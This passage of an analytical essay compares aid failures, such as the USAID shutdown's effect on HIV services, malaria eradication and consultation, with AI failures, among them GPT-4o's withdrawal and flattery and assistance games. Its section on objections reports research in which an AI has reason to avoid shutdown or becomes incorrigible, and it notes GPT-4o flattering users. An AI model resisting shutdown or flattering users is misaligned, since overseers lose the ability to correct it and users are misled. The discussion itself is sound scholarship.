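Those longer studies are expensive, and AI companies are becoming an important source of money for evaluation. Anthropic has committed $200 million to large trials of ambitious projects and policies, not all of them involving AI. The Agency Fund says it developed the ideas in its playbook, *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, partly through a programme for nonprofits that it runs with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development. Contributors to the playbook included Penda's Korom, Digital Green's head of technology, and Demombynes, who had helped to correct claims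 about the Millennium Villages.

People who build these tools know things that outside evaluators don't, so it makes sense to involve them in setting standards. Their influence is less worrying when independent researchers have other sources of funding. But the Center for Global Development's *Donors Weren't Spending a Lot on Evidence* warns that aid cuts now threaten the money donor agencies spend on finding out what works.

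## The closing of USAID: what happens when help stops

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump paused American foreign aid for 90 days. Four days later, the government ordered organisations to stop work on projects it funded. In March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of USAID's programmes. On 1 July the agency closed, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes. USAID had managed more than $35 billion in 2024. Trump and other critics called it wasteful and badly run, but millions of people relied on services it paid for.

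### What stopped first

The best records come from PEPFAR, the American programme that supported HIV treatment for about 20 million people. The stop-work order initially halted the whole programme. In February the government issued a waiver for some "life-saving" services, including treatment and care to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response*, a survey of clinics in 32 countries, notes that the waiver covered preventive drugs for pregnant and breastfeeding women. It did not cover most other people who took these drugs.

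Whether a clinic could reopen also depended on which American agency had funded it. A court order allowed programmes funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to resume on 11 February, while most of those funded by USAID received termination notices, according to *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing*. Patients did not choose the agency and may not have known which one paid for their care.

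Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, compared reports from 31,628 clinics and community sites before and after the freeze.

| PEPFAR-supported services | Year to September 2024 | Year to September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on treatment at the end of the year | 20.4 million | 20.1 million | −1% |
| HIV tests | 83.1 million | 68.4 million | −18% |
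| New diagnoses | 1.65 million | 1.24 million | −25% |
| People starting treatment | 1.64 million | 1.24 million | −24% |

The number of people starting preventive drugs fell by a third, and PEPFAR supported 62,541 fewer frontline health workers, a drop of 24 percent. Treatment held up much better than the services that find people who need it. The fall in diagnoses is a concern because people with HIV who go untested can become ill and infect others.

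Community sites, which typically do outreach, did 42 percent fewer tests, while clinics that reported throughout did 6 percent fewer. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) cites a study of 47 countries in which community-led services shrank by 85 percent for gay men and 82 percent for sex workers. Many of these people avoid ordinary clinics because they fear arrest or humiliation.

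The freeze also damaged the records. In the first quarter of 2025, the reported number of people on treatment dropped from 19.0 million to 15.5 million, mostly because clinics had not reported their figures. Another 441,822 patients had attended clinics that disappeared from the data by the end of the year, and Honermann and colleagues could not determine whether those patients were still getting their medicine. New clinics reported 370,846 patients, but fewer than half of the areas that lost a clinic gained a new one.

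### How many people have died?

The best-known estimate comes from a mid-2025 study in the *Lancet*, which projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The researchers first examined 133 countries between 2001 and 2021. They divided USAID's annual spending per person into four bands, from under $2 to over $7, and estimated how a country's death rate changed as it moved from one band to another. After adjusting for income, sanitation, the number of doctors and other differences, they found that death rates were 15 percent lower in the highest band than in the lowest.

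They then simulated the years to 2030 twice, once with USAID funding at its 2023 level and once with an 83 percent cut in 2025 and no funding afterwards. In the simulation, the cuts led to 14 million more deaths, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. That range assumes the model is right about what aid does. They also simulated a worst case, and American aid did not fall to zero. Congress passed a 2026 aid budget large enough to help prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths, according to the Center for Global Development's *Congress*.

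The same study credited USAID with preventing 91 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. Reason's *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?* calls this absurd. It calculates that only 79 million more people would have died if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, so USAID would have to be responsible for more than the entire improvement. This argument is weaker than it looks because the world's population aged over those years, which raised the overall death rate and hid some of the progress. Deaths from HIV might also have kept rising without treatment.

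Even so, 91 million is a lot to credit to one donor. Reason's better objection is that other donors worked in the same countries, so the study may have credited USAID with their results. The study's adjustments are also open to question. For example, it adjusted for access to piped water, which USAID itself helped to provide.

*I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a blog post, tested a much simpler version without those adjustments. It first found a similar result, about 14 percent fewer deaths in the highest band. When the blogger sorted countries into bands separately for each year, the figure fell to 6 percent, and with another common statistical model it was 5 percent. Neither could be distinguished from zero. A commenter replied that a simplified test of total deaths could easily miss a real effect on malaria or HIV. The exercise suggests that the size of the estimated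 effect depends heavily on technical choices, but it doesn't refute the study.

Other researchers have started from budgets instead of national death rates. They estimate how many lives each kind of health and humanitarian spending saves, then apply this to the money withdrawn. In *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, Kenny and Sandefur (2025) estimate 500,000 to 1 million deaths based on the fall in money paid out, or 670,000 to 1.6 million based on the fall in new commitments. The *Lancet* model gave about 1.8 million for 2025 alone. Brooke Nichols of Boston University has estimated more than 787,000 deaths from the cuts to USAID's health programmes, according to Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*. Her figure also comes from a model, not a count of known deaths.

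*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a follow-up study covering aid from all donors, projected 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if current trends continue and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development told CNN that precise numbers should be treated with caution, but thought it likely that "people will die in large numbers". His reading seems the fairest, since a toll in the hundreds of thousands is well supported, while the projections to 2030 depend on what governments do next.

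### What the newer data show

UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025, the fewest in more than 30 years. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* reports that one model projected 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths between 2025 and 2030, but the model assumed that American money would end completely and nobody would replace it. That did not happen in 2025, and treatment fell by only 1 percent.

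The cuts may still have caused harm. Deaths might have fallen further without them, and the UNAIDS figure is itself partly a model estimate. Because untreated HIV usually takes years to kill, the tests and diagnoses missed in 2025 will affect death rates mainly in later years.

Cholera kills within days, so the effects of aid cuts appear sooner than they do with slower diseases. The Center for Global Development found that reported cholera deaths in five countries rose from roughly 650 in 2023 to nearly 7,000 in 2025, while the American share of humanitarian funding in those countries fell from 37 to 27 percent. But some of the increase may have come before the cuts, and war and flooding also spread cholera.

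Rubio and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close the agency, have said that no deaths are linked to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children who died and whose parents believe that lost medical services played a part. The Associated Press has linked deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia to the cuts, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID and the deadly impacts* (2026). Such cases are good evidence against the claim that nobody died, but they can't establish the total number of deaths.

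There may never be an accurate count of the deaths. Refugees International (2026) reports that more than 2,000 clinics have closed, and closed clinics no longer record deaths. Aid recipients have always had trouble getting information back to donors, and here the donor's decision also ended the work of many of the people who collected that information.

### Why some countries coped better

The most obvious protection was money from other sources. POZ reported that domestic HIV funding rose by 4 percent in 2025 and made up nearly 60 percent of the total. International funding fell from $8.8 billion to $7.3 billion. By these figures, countries added about $0.4 billion of their own, enough to replace less than a third of the loss. Collins (2026), in *AIDS 2026*, notes that 55 countries plan to increase their HIV budgets, but only six by more than 10 percent.

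Poorer countries were less able to respond. The Center for Global Development reports that in 2023 American health aid exceeded the government's own health spending in Somalia, South Sudan and Malawi. To replace that aid, these governments would have had to more than double their health spending, which they could not do in a week.

Who employed the staff also mattered. A nurse on a government's payroll can keep working when a foreign contract ends, while an outreach worker paid through that contract probably can't. This may be one reason testing fell so much more at community sites than in clinics. South Africa pays for most of its own HIV programme, yet it lost more than 8,000 health workers supported by PEPFAR, according to a review in *Abstracts From AIDS 2026, the 26th International AIDS Conference* (2026).

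When aid stops, a patient with six months of pills at home can wait for a government to find a new supplier, but one who collects them monthly may miss doses within weeks. Advance warning would have given ministries time to hire staff and order drugs. Soon after the freeze, 86 percent of PEPFAR's partner organisations expected patients to lose access to treatment within a month. Most patients kept it, partly because of the waivers and because some governments quickly reassigned their own staff. Nobody has measured how much each of these protections contributed.

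### Three meanings of dependence

Critics of aid often say that it makes people dependent, which can mean three different things. A person may need a service because it works. A community may lose the ability to provide the service for itself. Or recipients may rely on a single funder, who can end the service however good it is.

There is nothing wrong with needing a service that works. UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that 32.1 million people are on HIV treatment. Without a cure, they will need it for the rest of their lives, whoever pays for it, and withdrawing it to make them less dependent would mean letting them die.

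Lost capacity and reliance on one funder are both faults in how the helper designed the service, but they don't always occur together. Between 2010 and 2023, government health spending and the health workforce grew nearly twice as fast in countries with PEPFAR as in those without it. The United States may have favoured countries that were improving anyway, but this growth doesn't suggest that American aid had eroded their ability to run a health system. Even so, they were still exposed to a decision in Washington to stop the funding.

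Accepting this exposure may still be worthwhile. Supporters credit PEPFAR with saving more than 26 million lives, and a country that had refused its money to stay independent would have had many more deaths. The mistake was leaving the exposure in place for two decades. The new American approach sends more health aid directly to governments in exchange for concessions such as access to health data. This could build local capacity but leave those governments just as exposed.

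### When a company withdraws an AI model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users complained that their workflows no longer worked, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers but not for free users. Users who could cancel a payment had more influence, much as Easterly would have expected.

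On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users chose the model each day. Because ChatGPT has so many users, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands signed petitions to keep the model.

Their distress shows that GPT-4o mattered to them, but not that it was good for them. OpenAI had to reduce the model's flattery in April 2025, and families suing the company have alleged that the model encouraged suicidal users. Losing it might have been painful but useful for someone whose attachment to it was crowding out other relationships. But someone who simply found its explanations clearer needed a working service, and was exposed to one company's decision to withdraw it. An Indian student whose free subscription ended in November 2026 was less exposed, because the basic version was still available.

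Companies and governments can also cut off access by country or by ownership. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms based in places, such as China, where it does not offer its products, wherever those companies operate. It gave security as a reason. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to send the most advanced closed models to many countries, then withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. A foreign hospital planning to run such a model on its own computers would have had to change its plans twice in four months.

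Italy provides some evidence of what happens when access to AI suddenly stops. Its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Many people got around the block. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so programmers had hardly had time to forget how to work without it.

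### Doctors working without their software

A Polish study of colonoscopy looked for lost skill more directly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, searching for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Four clinics introduced such software in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in the *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* how 19 experienced doctors did in those unaided examinations.

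In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and become less attentive when it was off.

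The study cannot establish this, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced, which suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also did not test whether the doctors would have recovered their old detection rate after a few weeks without AI.

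Even if the whole fall was a loss of skill, the software could still be worth having. If it raised detection from 28 to 34 percent when it was on, and unaided detection fell from 28 to 22 percent, patients would be better off on average as long as it worked more than half the time. The loss becomes serious if the software disappears for good. It would be more serious still if new doctors never learned to manage without it, which is closer to the loss of shared knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled.

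### What protection would cost

The simplest protection is a notice period before retiring a model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no notice in August 2025 and 15 days in 2026, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days to developers who build on its public models. But keeping an old model running uses computers that could serve more people with a newer one. A strict rule could also force a company to keep offering a model it knows is harmful, so any rule would need a safety exception. Notice also helps only those who have an alternative, so a year's warning that USAID would close would have helped South Africa's health ministry a great deal and Somalia's much less.

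Open weights offer stronger protection. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can keep using the model. But the company can't recall it. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version of GPT-4o, it could not have withdrawn that version from thousands of private machines. People can also strip out a published model's safeguards.

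Data export would let users take their conversations, instructions and records to another service. It costs little to provide and ChatGPT already allows some of it, but a new model given the same history won't behave the same way. For a farm advice service, moving the records could matter more, since they may include years of information about soils and harvests. Each additional copy also increases the risk that private information will leak.

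A ministry that hosts a model on its own servers no longer depends on a foreign company to stay in business and remain willing to serve it. Instead, it needs engineers, electricity and replacement chips. Penda Health's AI tool cost about 4 cents per patient. If a suitable server cost $20,000 a year, a clinic network would need more than 500,000 visits a year for running its own model to be cheaper, even before paying engineers. Patients would also still depend on the ministry alone to fund the service.

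None of these measures preserves skill. Doctors could do some examinations without AI, but those patients would lose the benefit of it. In the colonoscopy example, suppose working unaided a tenth of the time kept the doctors' own detection rate at 28 percent. Doctors would then find more adenomas overall only if the software was unavailable more than about 9 percent of the time. Practising on recorded examinations would put no patient at risk, but doctors would have to find time for it, and someone would have to check that it worked.

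## Which failures recur, and where AI differs from aid

When the United States froze its foreign aid, patients lost services that worked, whereas families in Bangladesh kept using wells that were poisoning them. Failures this different are unlikely to have a single cause, so the table groups the main cases from aid and AI by what went wrong and rates the evidence for each failure. "Strong" means records or a good trial clearly show the failure, "mixed" means studies disagree or show only part of it, and "absent" means nobody has measured it.

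| Failure | In aid | Evidence | In AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Thaba-Tseka offered farming help to families who lived mainly on mine wages | Strong | Tennessee pupils had an AI tutor one click away and seldom asked it for help | Mixed |
| A proxy in place of the benefit | Officials in Bangladesh counted people with germ-free water and did not test for arsenic | Strong | OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, and it began to flatter them | Strong |
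| Displaced local supply | Free grain may have discouraged Ethiopian farmers | Mixed | Free chatbots may have hurt Stack Overflow and Indian developers | Mixed for Stack Overflow, absent for India |
| One error repeated everywhere | Tanzania moved villages to roadsides across the country | Strong | One GPT-4o update reached about 500 million weekly users | Strong |
| Captured consultation | Chiefs kept their power in Sierra Leone's villages, but little money went missing | Mixed | Companies choose which of the public's suggestions to adopt | Absent |
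| Gains that miss the weakest | Indonesian officeholders got more than their share of welfare, but the effect was tiny | Mixed | Stronger pupils gained most in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, but not in Tennessee | Mixed |
| Unplanned withdrawal | HIV testing in American-funded programmes fell by 18 percent | Strong | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice | Strong |

These ratings cover only whether a failure happened. In aid, researchers have often also measured the harm, such as deaths from arsenic. Nobody knows how much harm was done by any of the three AI failures with strong evidence, and all three involve a single model, GPT-4o. A sceptic could fairly object that this is one company's trouble with one product, most of which it fixed within days.

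### Would asking people have prevented these failures?

Critics of aid often blame its failures on a lack of consultation, and Thaba-Tseka is evidence for their view. Livestock owners told the project's staff that improved breeds would die in the mountains. In Tanzania, the elders of Mahambe knew that the government had chosen barren land for their village. A helper that listened to these people would have made fewer mistakes.

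Bangladesh is harder to explain this way. Families wanted wells and paid for many of them, so if every village had held a meeting, villagers would probably have asked for more. In Ethiopia, hungry households had every reason to accept free wheat. Any harm fell on farmers who sold wheat, and a meeting of recipients might not have included them. HIV patients would surely have asked to keep their clinics open, but the American government could have ignored them.

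A trial in Kenya, described in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (Shapiro, 2019), tested more directly whether people benefit from getting the help they prefer. In a survey, 3,008 people in poor farming areas each named the amount of cash they would find just as good as a particular programme, which might be farm training, a package of seed and fertiliser, or 25 young chickens. A lottery then decided whether they received the programme or its cost in cash, between about $15 and $120.

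If recipients know best, those who received the option they valued more should have ended up better off. Shapiro found no sign of this in their consumption, assets, food security or emotional wellbeing. Cash and the programmes also had similar effects on average. But people who received cash scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on a measure of autonomy and were more likely to believe the charity trusted them. Similarly, letting villagers in Indonesia vote improved their opinion of a project without changing what kind of project they got.

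The trial only tested choices between cash and a sensible programme that experts had selected. Nobody had to consider a plan as bad as moving to barren land, and consultation may be more valuable for rejecting terrible plans than for choosing among decent ones. The amounts were also small, and answers to a hypothetical question about cash are an imperfect guide to what someone wants.

Failure to correct mistakes explains more of the cases than failure to consult. Thaba-Tseka continued for six years after an unfavourable appraisal, and people in Bangladesh kept installing untested wells long after scientists had found arsenic nearby. Neither explains the closing of USAID, where the funder stopped paying despite having plenty of information about the clinics.

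### Why smallpox eradication worked and malaria eradication did not

Smallpox eradication, one of aid's greatest successes, involved little consultation about its goal. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in a history of the effort, reports that 10 to 15 million people a year were catching the disease when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in January 1967. The last natural outbreak occurred in October 1977. Governments had agreed on the goal at the WHO's annual assembly, and a village that cared more about malaria or clean water could not make that the campaign's goal instead.

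Smallpox suited this approach because the need was nearly the same everywhere. One vaccine gave long-lasting protection and could survive tropical heat. The virus had no animal host, and its rash made cases easy to recognise. According to the chapter, the campaign "cannot serve as a template" for fighting other diseases, since no other human infection has all these features.

In its earlier campaign against malaria, the WHO wrongly assumed that the problem was the same everywhere. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes a standard plan based on spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that kills mosquitoes for months. The planners believed they already had all the knowledge they needed and had to prevent local departures from the plan. Programmes abandoned older methods,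 such as draining marshes, and preferred newly trained staff to experienced specialists who kept adapting the strategy.

But mosquitoes and living conditions varied. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided the insecticide, and nobody had a workable plan for tropical Africa. Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria specialists, yet its monitoring system failed to respond to four years of worsening figures before a major epidemic in 1968–69. The campaign still greatly reduced the area where malaria was common, though mostly in places that already had good control programmes.

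Villagers had no more say in the smallpox campaign's goal than in the malaria campaign's. Biology explains much of the difference in results, but the smallpox campaign was also better at finding its mistakes. Before 1967, health officials measured progress mainly by counting vaccinations. Several countries reported vaccinating at least half their people every year, yet smallpox remained common, partly because the vaccine was poor. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, recalled in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that perhaps 80 percent or more of the vaccines intended for use in 1967 were seriously substandard.

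The new campaign counted smallpox cases instead, so giving people useless vaccine no longer counted as progress. From 1974, staff aimed to find three-quarters of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to start containing each one within 48 hours of finding it.

They also relied heavily on local knowledge. In Indonesia, a health worker could show pupils at a school a picture of a child with smallpox and learn from them which houses had the disease. Bhattacharya (2008) found in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* that regional officials in South Asia often questioned instructions from headquarters, and that field workers negotiated with politicians and residents. One of the campaign's strategists describes it as "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth" in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a review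 of 118 publications.

Some officials vaccinated people by force. Bhattacharya considers these cases exceptional, and Cohen reports that compulsory vaccination provoked resistance. The campaign generally asked people how to end smallpox in their area, but not whether they wanted to make it a priority.

### Cash that recipients can spend as they like

Unconditional cash is a different kind of success because the helper doesn't need to know what each person wants. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied 653 villages in western Kenya, where GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each, or about three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year.

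The researchers also wanted to know how the cash affected people who didn't receive it. They used one lottery to decide whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in each area would receive cash, and a second to choose the villages. This let them compare places with a lot of new money nearby to places with much less.

Each dollar of aid raised local economic activity by about $2.50. This is possible because one person's spending is another's income. If people spend 71 cents of every extra dollar on local goods and services, the shopkeepers and workers who receive those 71 cents spend about 50 of them locally, the next group spends about 36, and so on. These rounds of spending add up to about $2.50.

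Households that received no cash were spending 13 percent more a year and a half after the payments began, largely because they earned more in wages. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when payments were at their highest. Egger and colleagues suggest that prices rose so little because local businesses had spare capacity. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, so it could serve more people without raising prices. Cash gives local producers more customers, unlike free grain, which competes with what they sell.

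These results come from one densely populated area near a main road, and the money came from outside. A government that raised taxes to pay for the same programme would reduce spending elsewhere. Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board, but the lotteries and published analysis plan make bias less likely.

In a follow-up to the experiment, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) estimate that the payments reduced deaths in the first year of life by 48 percent, or more than 19 per 1,000 births. More women gave birth in hospital, and women in late pregnancy or with a newborn worked about 24 fewer hours a week. But the effect faded quickly when the money arrived more than three months before or after the birth, so a charity still has to decide when to send the money, even if it lets recipients decide how to spend it.

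Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2026) found that most of the low-income Kenyans they studied preferred large, infrequent payments to the steady ones that welfare programmes usually provide, and some wanted to wait for their money. Being paid later in the year raised incomes a year and a half afterwards. But small changes in how much cash people had when asked affected their willingness to wait, so their answers were an imperfect guide to what would help them.

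Not everyone prefers cash, either. In a GiveDirectly survey, 95 percent of a random sample of its Kenyan recipients preferred cash, though they may have wanted to please the charity that had paid them. *Determinants of choosing in-kind benefits over cash* describes an experiment in Nepal in which about two-thirds of farmers chose goods over the same value in cash. Farmers who lived far from a market or had little savings were especially likely to choose goods.

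Some needs also require people to act together. A household with $1,000 can buy a roof or pay for a hospital birth, but it can't eradicate smallpox or build a road. Shapiro's simulations in *Exploring Recipient Preferences and Allocation Mechanisms in the Distribution of Development Aid* suggest that voting on shared projects helps recipients more than cash does when such needs are important and the budget is large. Cash may still do better when the budget is very small.

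### What famous failures leave out

Like Scott's examples, Thaba-Tseka is famous because it went badly, and studying only such cases can make a harmless feature look like a cause of failure. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 aid projects, 800 consulted nobody and 200 consulted recipients. One in ten failed in each group, so consultation made no difference. But 80 of the 100 failures had consulted nobody, because most projects hadn't, and someone who studied only the failures might conclude that consultation prevents failure.

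The same mistake almost prevented the eradication of smallpox. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed, and many health experts had concluded that eradication was impossible. In 1966, the smallpox plan needed 58 votes in the WHO's assembly to be funded, and it received 60. According to Cohen, the WHO's director-general was so sure the campaign would fail that he wanted an American to run it so that the United States would be blamed.

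Famous successes can mislead too. Bhattacharya warns against official histories in which a few leaders in Geneva direct everything, because they leave out the local staff who changed the plan. Trials such as the ones that tested cash transfers in Kenya or village grants in Sierra Leone are better evidence of what usually happens, because the researchers chose the places before anyone knew the results.

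Public discussion of AI probably has a similar bias. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery, so it became famous. Few people would write about an update that improved medical advice, or one that made it slightly worse in a language the company rarely tests.

### When a helper should ask

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical model of a helper who doesn't know what someone wants. It defines a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a person and a machine. Only the person knows the goal, but both receive the same score, which depends on how well they achieve it. The shared score gives the machine a reason to learn about the goal and the person a reason to teach it.

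A simple example shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose a helper has two plans. Plan A suits 60 percent of people and plan B suits the rest. Getting the right plan is worth 10 points to a person, getting the wrong one costs 5, and asking which plan they need costs 1. If the helper gives everyone plan A, the average result is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

This looks like a success on average, but it harms 40 percent of people. If the helper asks and everyone answers correctly, each person gets the right plan and the average is 10 − 1 = 9.

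Now suppose that a share e of people give an answer that misreports what they need, and so get the wrong plan. The average result of asking becomes:

10 × (1 − e) − 5 × e − 1 = 9 − 15e

Asking yields 9 − 15e, where e is the share of answers that are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, it yields 7.5. Asking stops being worthwhile when a third are wrong, because the yield has then fallen to 4.

The result also depends on how much people's needs vary. If plan A suited 95 percent of people, giving it to everyone would yield 9.25, which is better than asking even if every answer were correct. Smallpox vaccination was close to this, but the right farming advice usually depends on a family's soil, money and other sources of income.

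Making questions easier to ask helps only if enough of the answers are right. If asking required a home visit that took 4 points off the result, it would stop being worthwhile once 13 percent of answers were wrong. If asking took off no points, that limit would rise to 40 percent. Above 40 percent, even a helper that could question everyone without losing points would do better to give everyone plan A.

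People may give wrong answers because they don't know what would help or because they leave out something important. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often omit what seems obvious to them, so even a very capable assistant will need to ask questions. People may also answer strategically, like the Indian villagers who asked for tree seedlings because they knew the project supplied them.

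In an assistance game, people have a reason to act in ways that show the machine what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who makes two office items while a machine watches. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But if she does that here, the machine might make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the machine can infer that she wants both and make 50 of each, worth 50.

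### Objections to the assistance game

Similar reasoning suggests that a machine should let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a machine has an incentive to allow this if it is unsure what a person wants and the person is reasonably rational. The person will usually stop it only when it is about to do something bad, so being stopped is useful information.

Both conditions can fail. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a machine has less reason to defer if it is very confident about what someone wants and knows that the person often acts irrationally. This is similar to a high e in the example. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine that knows things the person doesn't may sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational.

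This result is uncomfortable because good AI advisers will often be better informed than the people they advise. Clinicians in Nairobi, for example, often did not follow sound warnings from their AI tool. But Tanzania's officials also thought they knew better, and a machine that overrides people whenever it rates its own judgment as better would be dangerous if that judgment were wrong.

A machine can also be wrong about which goals people might have. In the two-plan example, the helper would never discover that some people needed a third plan. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in a machine's description of people's goals can remove its incentive to obey a command to shut down. The planners in Lesotho made a comparable mistake. They could have asked every family which farm improvement it wanted and still have missed that most of the family's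 income came from the mines.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that a person may have no single, consistent goal for the machine to discover. Someone deciding whether to leave home for a better job may care about both family and money, with no fixed view of how much of one they would give up for the other. Asking them could still help by making the choice clearer, but their answer would partly be a decision they made during the conversation.

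For years, researchers could solve only simple assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) showed that machines can learn to play complex ones, and proposed training language models this way instead of with human ratings. The method still needs an accurate model of how people respond to an assistant, which would be much harder to build for everyone who uses a chatbot than for a single task.

### How AI differs from an aid agency

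An AI assistant can ask each person what they need far more easily than an aid worker can, but so far assistants usually guess. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half left out important information. The seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a follow-up question in response to fewer than 11 percent of incomplete requests. Larger models were not clearly better.

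Models often guess even when they can tell that a question is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models questions with several possible meanings. When asked directly whether the questions were ambiguous, most models recognised that the majority were, though they also mislabelled many clear questions as ambiguous. When asked only to answer the questions, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so only about 5 percent of the time. Su and Cardie think this is because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful.

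Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either questioned everyone or asked things too vague to be useful. Training seems to work better. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that drew out the missing information on more than 88 percent of vague requests, without asking too many questions about complete ones. A wrong guess does less harm in a conversation than in a building project, because a user who notices it can correct it in the next message.

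AI help can also change quickly. An assistant can revise its advice as soon as a farmer says she can't afford a spray. OpenAI quickly withdrew an update that made its model flatter users, while Peru's government could not change or withdraw its laptops as quickly.

Many users can also abandon an assistant that doesn't help them, while someone who depends on a single clinic rarely can. But leaving protects people only if the alternatives are better. The seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from several companies, and all of them tended to guess rather than ask questions, so switching between them would not have helped much. This shows that competing companies can produce products with the same weakness, though it doesn't prove that the models make the same mistakes about medicine or farming.

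A mistake in a popular model can reach many countries on the same day. Aid agencies have also repeated mistakes across borders, but more slowly. For example, countries joined the malaria campaign over several years.

The assistance game leaves out the company that builds the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their machine with an employee, who has desires of their own. The machine's only goal is to get the person what they want, and it can go wrong only through lack of information. But the company has its own interests, including revenue and growth. If users would rather get an instant answer than a clarifying question, the company may train its assistant to guess, even when asking would have led to better advice.

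The problem becomes more complicated when a government pays for the service. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied machines that serve several people with different goals, and warn that those people may misrepresent what they want in order to influence the result. A farmer who uses Kerala's service and knows that officials will use its records to help direct subsidies has a reason to report a smaller harvest than she had. If she does, she will get advice meant for a poorer farm. Keeping the advice separate from the subsidy decisions might make her answers more honest, but making the questions easier to ask would not.
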